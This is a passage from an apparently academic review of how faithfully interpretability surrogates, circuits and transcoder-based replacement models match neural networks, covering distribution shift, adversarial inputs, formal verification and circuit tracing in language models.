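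There is good evidence that networks can represent an important feature weakly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two outputs from 32 binary inputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output was 1 if an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The networks computed both perfectly on held-out inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Along the two directions of greatest variation, the data formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. A surrogate that kept just these two directions would probably do little better than chance on the hard output.

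Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the difference, but the easy feature still dominated. A feature's strength also depends on how often it occurs in the training data, and a feature that is rare in training may be common after a shift. Lampinen and colleagues warn that these biases depend on the network and the task and can reverse. The share of variation that a simplification retains is therefore a poor guide to how much of the computation it captures.

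Their experiment supports only half of the explanation. Both features matter on every test input, so a surrogate without the hard one would fail an ordinary test. The gaps in code completion require a feature that is necessary on unfamiliar inputs but mostly unnecessary on familiar ones. Friedman and colleagues have some indirect evidence of such a feature from the bracket network. When they plotted keys and queries for depths beyond 10, the deeper levels appeared roughly where expected but were crowded together, perhaps because the network separates them along directions missing from the plot. A direct test would restore the discarded directions one at a time and check which ones improve agreement on deep sentences but not on shallow ones.

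Neither explanation covers the simplification that restricts attention to one position, because it discards no directions and uses no data. A simplification can fail outside the training distribution just because what it omits, such as attention to lower-scoring positions, is no longer negligible there.

### Several subcircuits of one small network

Researchers can also simplify a network by removing whole parts of it. They keep a set of components and connections, called a circuit or subcircuit, and replace the signals on every other connection with zeros, averages or values from another input. They don't train any new components. If the reduced network still behaves like the full one on some task, researchers commonly treat the circuit as an explanation of how the network does that task.

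Researchers can test every subcircuit in a very small network. Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this for networks that compute simple logical functions and found many subcircuits that made no errors, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). A 2026 replication used a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several subcircuits gave the correct output for all four possible inputs, and many of them were not contained in one another.

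Testing the subcircuits beyond the training data did not settle which was the right one. The replication added noise to the inputs and stretched them, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), where the output should still be 1. When the network had been trained on noisy inputs, neither test clearly separated the two best subcircuits. The tests did separate the candidates when the network had been trained with almost no noise, but one subcircuit held up better under noise and another on stretched inputs. The outputs of the leading candidates differed widely away from the four training points.

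A possible reason is that noisy training constrains the network's outputs over a wider area, so that subcircuits which match it at the four points also behave sensibly beyond them. Although this is only a toy example, it suggests that a surrogate can agree with a network far from the test data without sharing its mechanism, and that the agreement may depend on how the network was trained.

### Circuits in larger language models

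Language models also have more than one matching circuit per task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, an early, fairly small language model, completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna". They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96 connections but both ranked the correct name above the other in every test sentence. They then found 20 distinct circuits for the task. The search chooses from about 32,500 connections, which may be enough for it to assemble a new solution instead of finding one that GPT-2 uses.

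These circuits all passed a test on familiar sentences, but that test doesn't show how such circuits do on shifted inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a fairly mild shift by changing how common the words were. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the task, the model reads a string of random words, sees the opening words again, and must copy the word that came next. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, most from words in a narrow frequency range.

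In the largest model, two circuits found with equally common words shared only about 39% of their combined connections, compared with 37% for circuits found with words of different frequency. But the connections that appeared at only one frequency improved accuracy at the other frequencies almost as much as at their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ in their connections but carry out the same computation.

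That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that every one of these circuits will reproduce the model's outputs on all words. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92.1% of sequences of common words, while circuits found with common words were right on only 71.7% of sequences of rarer words. The full model was at least 92.9% accurate at every frequency. The circuits found with common words were slightly smaller, which may explain their lower accuracy. On a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, circuits found with common words had the advantage in four of the five models.

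Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made larger changes to the inputs and used larger models. Alongside GPT-2, they tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have roughly 7 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself, and looked for a separate circuit on each variant. They then tested each circuit on related variants, using this score:

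faithfulness = (circuit's preference − baseline) / (full model's preference − baseline)

Preference here means how strongly the circuit or model favours the correct answer over a wrong one, and the baseline is the preference that remains when researchers ablate the whole circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit's preference equals the full model's. If the score uses averages over prompts, errors on different prompts can cancel. For example, if the baseline is 0 and the full model's preference is 4 on each of two prompts, a circuit with preferences of 7 and 1 also scores 1.

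The table counts pairs of variants by whether each one's circuit also worked on the other.

| Task | Worked in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Each pair involves two transfers, so 100 of the 272 transfers (37%) failed. The box task supplies most of the pairs, so it largely determines that percentage. A transfer counted as a failure whenever the shortfall exceeded the noise in the scores, so some failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit found on prompts that asked about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth.

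The gap that Friedman and colleagues found in small networks also appears in models with several billion parameters, at least for some tasks. Many matching circuits have also been found in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. All of these models are much smaller than today's leading models.

Circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred every time in Rai and colleagues' tests, yet the copying head in the code networks had the largest gap of all. One possible reason is that circuit methods remove connections but leave each remaining head intact, including its weakly represented features, whereas projection discards those features. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different models and different kinds of shift.

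### Mixed circuits and misleading scores

A researcher can try to avoid transfer failures by including every kind of input when searching for the circuit. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and the box task in equal parts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, while circuits found on each task separately scored 0.92 and 0.60. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks seem to depend on different mechanisms. The mixed circuit combined connections from both.

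Widening the data in this way can therefore make a circuit faithful over a larger domain but harder to interpret. A reader could mistake the mixed circuit for a single mechanism and could not detect the error from its scores. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping inputs by which connections contribute most to the output, then finding a circuit for each group. The grouping largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant. For the remaining pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. The method also does not specify how to decide which circuit applies to a new input, which would be necessary to state its domain.

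Circuit scores can mislead even when the prompts don't change. When researchers replace the signals on discarded connections, the remaining components receive inputs unlike those in the intact network, so the test itself creates a distribution shift inside the network. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size using a standard score based on how far a circuit's output probabilities are from the model's. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the score rated one circuit higher even though it reproduced the model's behaviour less well on held-out prompts.

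Some reversals are to be expected, because matching output probabilities is different from matching final answers. Geng and colleagues' measure of behaviour also relies on replaced signals, so it isn't a neutral standard. But restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 persistent reversals that they selected for study, so the replacement is at least part of the cause. The type of replacement signal also matters. In one set of comparisons on a task about years, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

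Bayat Makou and colleagues found an even larger effect of the test procedure. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the selected connections, which can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Any claim about where a circuit applies should therefore specify which inputs the test used, what it kept, and what replaced the rest.

### Stable circuits on shifted images

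Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to make circuits transfer better by removing parts that depend on the particular examples used to find them. They repeat the search many times with examples deleted at random, and keep only the components that are selected consistently. A circuit for "African crocodile" lost neurons that responded to birds and kept neurons that responded to teeth. On shifted sets of images, the stable circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons.

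The method comes with a guarantee that the stable components stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here p is the chance of deleting each example, and τ is the share of searches that must agree about a component. If p and τ are both 0.9, r is 4. A real distribution shift would change far more than four examples, and the guarantee covers which components belong to the circuit, not whether its outputs match the network's. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain the improvement on shifted images, which is an experimental finding.

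It also concerns accuracy, and a circuit can become more accurate without becoming more faithful. This happened with attention to one position on deeply nested brackets. The full network probably also makes more mistakes on shifted images, and a faithful circuit should make the same mistakes.

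## Adversarial inputs: average agreement and worst-case agreement

Nobody chose the defendants in the second state to make the surrogates fail, but an attacker would choose inputs for that purpose, and such failures can barely lower average fidelity. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with an image classifier on every image with a certain alteration, and one in a million of the images the classifier normally receives has that alteration. This disagreement lowers fidelity by 0.0001 percentage points, and a test on 10,000 ordinary images has only about a 1% chance of including even one altered image.

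Random sampling close to a particular image is not much better. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, usually on a scale of 256 steps. If each value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the image has 3³⁰⁷² versions, a number with 1,466 digits. An attacker searches these versions for one that works, while a random test covers a few thousand.

Worst-case fidelity depends only on the largest gap between the outputs of the surrogate and the black-box model in a region. The average gap cannot exceed the largest, so a limit on the largest gap also limits the average gap under any distribution shift that stays inside the region. When the outputs are classes, a single disagreement reduces worst-case fidelity to zero, so researchers often compare the models' numerical scores instead.

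### How far one test result reaches

Testing both models at one input limits the gap between their outputs at nearby inputs if neither output can change too quickly. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance from x to y) for every pair of inputs x and y. With a constant of 5, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5.

Suppose an analyst has tested both models at x and wants to know about x′, which is within distance r. She can get from f(x′) to g(x′) in three steps, by way of the outputs at x:

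|f(x′) − g(x′)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + r(L_f + L_g)

Within distance r of x, the gap therefore grows by at most r times the sum of the two Lipschitz constants. If the surrogate matches the black box exactly at x, the constants add up to 2, and the tolerated error is 0.1, then the surrogate's error is tolerable at every input within 0.05 of x. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that someone who knows the black box's constant can certify a region this way before making any queries.

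The bound is loose when the network is steep and the surrogate is flat. Take a black box with one input between 0 and 1 and the output f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), a straight line with a fine ripple that makes the slope as high as 11. The surrogate g(x) = x has a slope of 1. Within 0.1 of a tested input, the bound allows the gap to grow by 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, which is more than the whole range of the surrogate's output, but the true gap is never more than 0.01. The bound is so much larger because it allows for the network climbing at its steepest all the way while the surrogate falls, and here the network's slope varies and the surrogate rises.

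For a real network, even finding the Lipschitz constant is difficult. Multiplying the most that each layer can stretch a distance gives a simple upper limit, but for ten layers that each stretch distances by up to 3, that limit is 59,049. An auditor who can only run the model can't get any upper limit from its outputs, since the output may change faster between inputs she hasn't tried. The loan tree has no Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at each split. The bound works for it only inside a leaf, where the output doesn't change.

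A difference in steepness can also guarantee disagreement. If the black box's score changes by *a* between two inputs and the surrogate's changes by *b*, the surrogate must be off by at least |*a* − *b*|/2 on at least one of them. Changing all 3,072 values of a small image by 1% of their range moves it a distance of 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55. Suppose this lowers a classifier's "dog" score from 0.9 to 0.1. A surrogate with a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 can change by only 0.11 over that distance, so it is off by at least 0.34 on the original or the altered image. Refitting can lower this minimum error only by making the surrogate steeper.

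### Features people do not recognise

In an influential paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such small changes work because image classifiers use "non-robust features", patterns that predict the correct class well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. In one of their main experiments, as described in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), they altered images so that a classifier gave a chosen class, then labelled each image with that class, so an altered dog might be labelled "cat". In one version they chose the classes at random, which left only the non-robust features to predict the labels. Networks trained on such images could still classify ordinary ones.

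This is a problem for any surrogate written in terms people recognise. Suppose the surrogate's inputs are visible features, such as pointed ears, whiskers and a long snout. The alteration changes none of these features, so the surrogate gives the same output for the original and altered images, while the classifier gives two different outputs. The surrogate therefore disagrees with the classifier on at least one of the images, regardless of its rule or how much data the analyst used to fit it.

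The later paper *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that these features are less alien than they seem, because many are entangled with features people recognise. For example, a network might respond to a small but highly predictive part of an animal, such as a dog's nose, and an attacker can easily exploit that response. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the claim that the features are useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* accepts that some adversarial images use non-robust features but argues that others are "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in one particular set of weights.

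How well a surrogate can work depends on which account is right. If the features are entangled with recognisable ones, a more detailed vocabulary might capture part of the behaviour. If they are regular patterns that people can't see, a surrogate could include them, but a reader would not understand it. If the cause is a blind spot in one set of weights, it may follow no pattern. The surrogate could then only list it as an exception, and the list would probably go out of date when the network was retrained.

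Two similar inputs with the same predicted class can also receive very different attributions, as *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed. For 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it found that the direction that changes an attribution fastest is nearly perpendicular to the direction that changes the prediction fastest. An analyst who checks only whether the output is stable could easily miss an unstable explanation.

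The rippled line shows how this can happen even when the explanation is correct. Its slope swings between 11 and −9 over a distance of about 0.003. Linear surrogates fitted very close to two neighboring inputs could therefore have steep slopes of opposite sign, and both would be accurate at that scale. The 2017 paper likewise attributes much of the fragility to the networks themselves, and it does not conclude that interpretations are meaningless. A person can also deliberately build a black box or a surrogate so that the explanation misleads.

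### A limit from algorithmic information theory

A better fitting method can't always close the gap. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation sufficiently simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. If an explanation g of a model f has K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for some x.

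If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) then could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is correct but is of little use to an analyst. It does not locate the error or limit its size, and the one disagreement it guarantees might be on an input that nobody will ever submit. Rao also claims that a simpler explanation must have some average error, which is false if the average leaves out the inputs on which the explanation and the black box differ. For example, if the test data consist of one input, a surrogate that always returns the black box's output for that input has no average error.

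The analyst also cannot check whether the theorem applies to her model, because no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The length of any program that reproduces the model is an upper limit on the model's complexity, but a shorter program may exist. The number of parameters is a poor substitute, because a network with a million parameters may have learned only the rule "x2 ≥ 0", which one line of code would explain exactly.

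Some large models have exact surrogates. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer (2020) showed how to turn any random forest or boosted set of trees into the smallest single decision tree that gives the same output on every input. Such a surrogate has perfect fidelity even on inputs chosen by an attacker. But finding this tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and the tree may still be too large to read.

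A surrogate can be too large to read even when some error is allowed. Rao describes one that divides the input space into equal cells and assigns every point in a cell the black box's output at the cell's centre. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, the black box has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the tolerated error is 0.1. With two features, 64 cells are enough. With ten, the surrogate needs 16 cells along each side, or about a trillion in total. A better-designed surrogate might need far fewer, but this example shows that a worst-case guarantee doesn't make a surrogate readable.

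### Certifying agreement over a region

Neural network verification offers tighter guarantees than the Lipschitz bound. A verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, even when the region contains infinitely many. A common approach starts with the range of each input value and works out the range of each neuron's value, layer by layer. If every output in the final range has the property, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier can split the region into smaller pieces and try again. Verification is NP-hard in general, though *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports rapid recent progress in the size of network that verifiers can handle.

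For a surrogate, the property to verify is that its output stays within a set tolerance of the black box's. Bounding the two models separately can overstate how much they differ. If both scores can be anywhere from 0 to 1, their difference appears to range from −1 to 1, even if the scores never differ by more than 0.01 on the same input. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) instead track the difference through both networks, layer by layer. They tested this on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, reading handwritten digits and classifying particle jets. In each comparison, the second network was a pruned copy of the first. The method loses its advantage as the weights diverge, so it would probably help less with a surrogate of a different design.

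Teuber and colleagues consider it typically impossible to prove that a pruned network always gives the same class as the original over a large region, because pruning inevitably changes some outputs. They therefore require agreement only where the original is confident, since its scores can then change somewhat without changing the class. Under the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, 90% confidence means that the top score leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A copy must choose the same class if each of its scores differs from the original's by less than half that lead. For some of the particle networks, however, the guarantee covered only inputs on which the original was at least 99.99999% confident.

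Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to circuits in image networks. They found each circuit by starting with the whole network and removing parts one at a time, keeping a removal only if the circuit's output stayed within a tolerance of the network's. The ordinary version of this search checks three test images. The certified version checks every image within a small distance of those three, using a verifier that runs the network and the circuit side by side on the same input.

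| Images | Parts in the network | Average circuit size, ordinary / certified | Ordinary circuits that stayed within tolerance nearby | Average time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
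| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits necessarily stayed within tolerance, because the search rejects any removal that the verifier can't approve. The ordinary search took less than a second on average, but three images are a very weak test. A fairer baseline would have searched for nearby disagreements before each removal. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, so in these networks ensuring worst-case agreement took a lot of computing time but added little complexity.

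The networks are tiny by current standards. The one for handwritten digits has 10,479 parameters, while the language models in recent circuit studies have billions. The guarantees also cover only small neighbourhoods around a few images.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) fitted a short program to a circuit that decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double mark. The program matched the circuit on every example in the data set, but a solver that searched the whole of a small, bounded domain found an input on which they disagreed. The input had three symbols, a double quotation mark with an exclamation mark on each side. The program chose the double mark, apparently the right answer, while the circuit chose the single one. As in the two-feature example, the program's rule was better than the one the model had learned.

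Exact agreement was harder to reach in a model the size of GPT-2. A circuit for closing brackets was right on every prompt used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Selecting on more prompts raised this to 255 of 256, and a further round reached 512 of 512 only by keeping all 144 attention heads. To make a proof possible, Somani rebuilt part of the model, removing its normalisation steps and replacing attention heads with short programs. The resulting circuit for closing quotations has three connections, and a verifier confirmed its choices on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds. The proof applies to the rebuilt model and cannot explain the original.

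Weaker guarantees are easier to obtain, but an attacker can exploit the cases they don't cover. For example, the boxes that Havasi and colleagues certify may be unfaithful in up to 1% of their volume, and an attacker can choose an input from that part. Training a surrogate on altered inputs, as ROPE does, may reduce the worst gap between the surrogate and the model but doesn't prove a limit on it.

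An analyst without access to the black box's weights can't use these verifiers, but she can still search for inputs on which the surrogate and the black box disagree, as an attacker would, instead of sampling inputs at random. One large disagreement proves that the worst case is at least that bad. Finding none is only weak evidence of agreement, and its strength depends on how good the search was.

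### Leaving adversarial inputs out of the domain

She could also declare adversarial inputs outside the surrogate's domain. This is reasonable if the surrogate is only meant to predict how a classifier will sort ordinary photographs in an archive that nobody has reason to attack. Somani openly limits the domain to a fixed list of prompts, and the published evidence includes a counterexample from outside that list.

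For images, the boundary of the domain is hard to state. The word "adversarial" describes how somebody made an image, which a reader usually can't tell from the image itself. Chemists' rules for detecting unfamiliar compounds are unlikely to help, because an altered photograph is much closer to its original than two ordinary photographs usually are to each other. A domain that includes small neighbourhoods of ordinary images therefore includes adversarial images too. A list of exact images avoids this problem but doesn't cover new photographs.

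If the analyst excludes adversarial inputs, the surrogate can't support any claim about security. For instance, the bank could not use the loan tree to determine whether an applicant can turn a refusal into an approval by rewording a job title.

Excluding adversarial inputs also weakens claims about ordinary ones. Suppose a surrogate attributes the output "cat" to pointed ears and whiskers. A reader will infer that the output would stay the same as long as the ears and whiskers did, and an altered image tests this directly. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the classifier also uses non-robust features on ordinary photographs, so excluding altered images removes evidence of how it classifies ordinary ones. The analyst can still say that the classifier usually outputs "cat" for ordinary photographs with pointed ears and whiskers, but not that it does so because of them.

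She loses less by excluding the failure if the altered image exploits a flaw in one set of weights, since that flaw may not affect the classifier's ordinary outputs. But she would need some evidence that the failure is of this kind, and the surrogate's fidelity on ordinary images doesn't provide it.

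## Replacement models for language models

To build a replacement model, researchers keep most of the network, swap some of its components for more interpretable ones, and train the new components to imitate the old. The result is a compromise between a surrogate fitted only to the network's outputs and a circuit extracted from the network. The surrogate can compute those outputs differently from the network, and the circuit can consist of parts that nobody can interpret.

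### From a layer to a transcoder

Each layer of a transformer usually has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes the information at each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers kept for each position. Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

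A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this. It converts a list of activations x into a much longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and then converts the features back:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), reconstruction = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on active features. Only a few features are active at a time, so a researcher can try to label each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

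A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

### Circuit tracing

The best-known replacement models come from Anthropic, which develops Claude. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active at each token and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for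 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active at each token and an average error of 21.7%.

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP in the 18-layer model gives a replacement model that predicts the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Fidelity on all text is probably higher, since the test leaves out the easy tokens. But it also leaves out every token that the original got wrong, as the count for code completion does.

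As in the circuit tests, the substitution itself causes a distribution shift inside the network. Later parts of the transcoder receive slightly wrong activations, and the errors can compound from layer to layer even on familiar text.

### Exact agreement on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the gap between each MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and add it back as a constant error term. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Every internal activation and output then matches the original exactly.

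The local model is only guaranteed to match the original on the prompt used to compute its error terms. Suppose an MLP outputs 0.80 on that prompt and the transcoder outputs 0.65, so the error term is 0.15. On another prompt, the MLP outputs 0.50 and the transcoder 0.60. Adding the old error term gives 0.75, which is 0.25 too high, whereas the transcoder alone was 0.10 too high. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

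Exact agreement is also no evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that always output zero would pass the same test, because the error terms would make up the whole difference. The share of influence on the output that passes through features rather than error terms is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues measure this share on attribution graphs, which link the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output by how much each contributes to the next. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph runs from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each initial in the right place.

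On one prompt, a score that rewards complete explanations was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for ordinary transcoders with the same number of features. On a request for malware written in scrambled letters and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace what had led the model to refuse. Ameisen and colleagues expected this because the prompt is so unlike typical text. Since the outputs still match exactly, comparing them would not show that the prompt lies outside the domain where the explanation works.

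Fixing the attention weights limits which questions a replacement model can answer, as well as which inputs it applies to. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features around "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention, which the method does not explain.

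Extending an explanation from one prompt to many is hard. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. They had more success with sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such sums, so they could record what each feature does on the entire domain. This exposed mistakes in their labels. For example, they had used examples from ordinary text to label one feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

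Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read connections between features directly from the weights, which do not depend on the prompt. Many strong connections join features that are never active together in ordinary text. The team filters these out using statistics on which features occur together. The remaining connections are easier to interpret, but which ones remain depends on the text used to compute the statistics. A connection that the filter removed might matter on unusual inputs.

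### Perturbation tests

To test whether a graph describes the original model, researchers have to change something and compare the results. Ameisen and colleagues suppress a feature inside the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. These contrasts are like those a domain should include, except that they alter the network's internal state instead of the prompt.

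For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98. The approximate size stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as if Haiku had added 9 and 9. But suppressing the features for a final 9 changed the answer to 91, when by the same reasoning it should have been 92. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the approximate size but was not precise enough to predict the new answer.

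The systematic tests used the 18-layer model. In one, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared its predicted influence on later features with the measured effect. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, was 0.72. This test ignores whether an effect is an increase or a decrease, so it is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter, but not that they predict what effect removing them will have.

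Another test made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model and compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. If that error is relative to the squared size of the true response, the lowest possible value at a similarity of 0.8 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. So the replacement's responses were probably about the right size at first, and most of the error came from their direction. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, and the sizes could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders.

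Several choices make these results look better than an ordinary comparison would. The tests held attention weights fixed in the original model too, so they miss any effect of a change on what the model attends to. Under these conditions, direct effects between features are almost certain to match, so only the indirect effects are a real test. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the greatest effect, and they often had to push a feature far below zero to change the output. These confirmations would be more convincing if the team had chosen the layers and the strength of the intervention in advance.

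### A toy model of mechanistic faithfulness

The perturbation tests are meant to detect failures of mechanistic faithfulness, in which the replacement gets the right activations by a different computation. These failures can have causes other than poor reconstruction. Olah (2025) gives a very small example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note whose claims he asks readers to treat with low confidence. He argues that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models what a network represents, whereas a transcoder models what it computes and so can compute it the wrong way.

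The network in his example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each number is either 0 or drawn at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder with a sparsity penalty recovers these neurons almost exactly.

Olah then makes one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, for instance as 5% of the data. The network handles p like any other input, with one active neuron for each of the three 1s. The transcoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by handling p with a single feature, and it learns one that adds this to the output:

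p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

With a suitable strength λ and threshold b, the feature responds to p and outputs p. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also change so that they stay inactive on p. The transcoder has memorised an input that the network processes like any other. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

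Olah gives no figures for errors on new inputs, but some invented weights show how they arise. Take only inputs without negative numbers, which the network returns unchanged. Let the memorised feature have strength x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, and let each ordinary feature have the strength of its own number minus the other two, with any negative strength set to zero. For the first three numbers, the outputs are:

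| Input | Network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (4, 4, 4) |

If each number is nonzero 5% of the time, fewer than 1% of the random inputs have two or more of the first three numbers nonzero. Failures like the one in the third row therefore add little to the average training error, and the case in the last row never occurs in training. On data where those numbers are often nonzero together, the transcoder would often fail.

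Olah tests a remedy based on the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Lowering x₁ slightly from its value in p lowers only the first output of the network, but with the weights above it lowers all three outputs of the transcoder. Olah penalises the difference between the two Jacobians during training. Comparing them in full would take a lot of computation, so he compares how the network and the transcoder respond to a small change in a random direction, which gives the same penalty on average.

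The penalty removed the memorised feature, although some ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder could circumvent the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. In real networks, an exact match may not be desirable, because part of the Jacobian is a side effect of several concepts sharing the same neurons. The penalty also compares the two Jacobians only at training inputs, so it does not directly ensure a match on inputs far from the training data.

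Olah also offers a reason to think that transcoders cannot diverge too far from the original model. Each one has to reproduce the residual stream after a single nonlinear step. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same list by very different methods, but if their memory must also match after every operation, they are probably the same algorithm. A transcoder can still memorise, as his own example shows, but one that replaces a single layer has little room to reorganise a computation that runs through many.

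### Skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders have more room, because an early feature can write to later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a hand-built network with four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false. The network outputs "true" if exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. It does so in two layers:

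e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The first layer checks each pair and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly into the second layer. Ordinary transcoders, each trained for a single layer, preserved the two steps.

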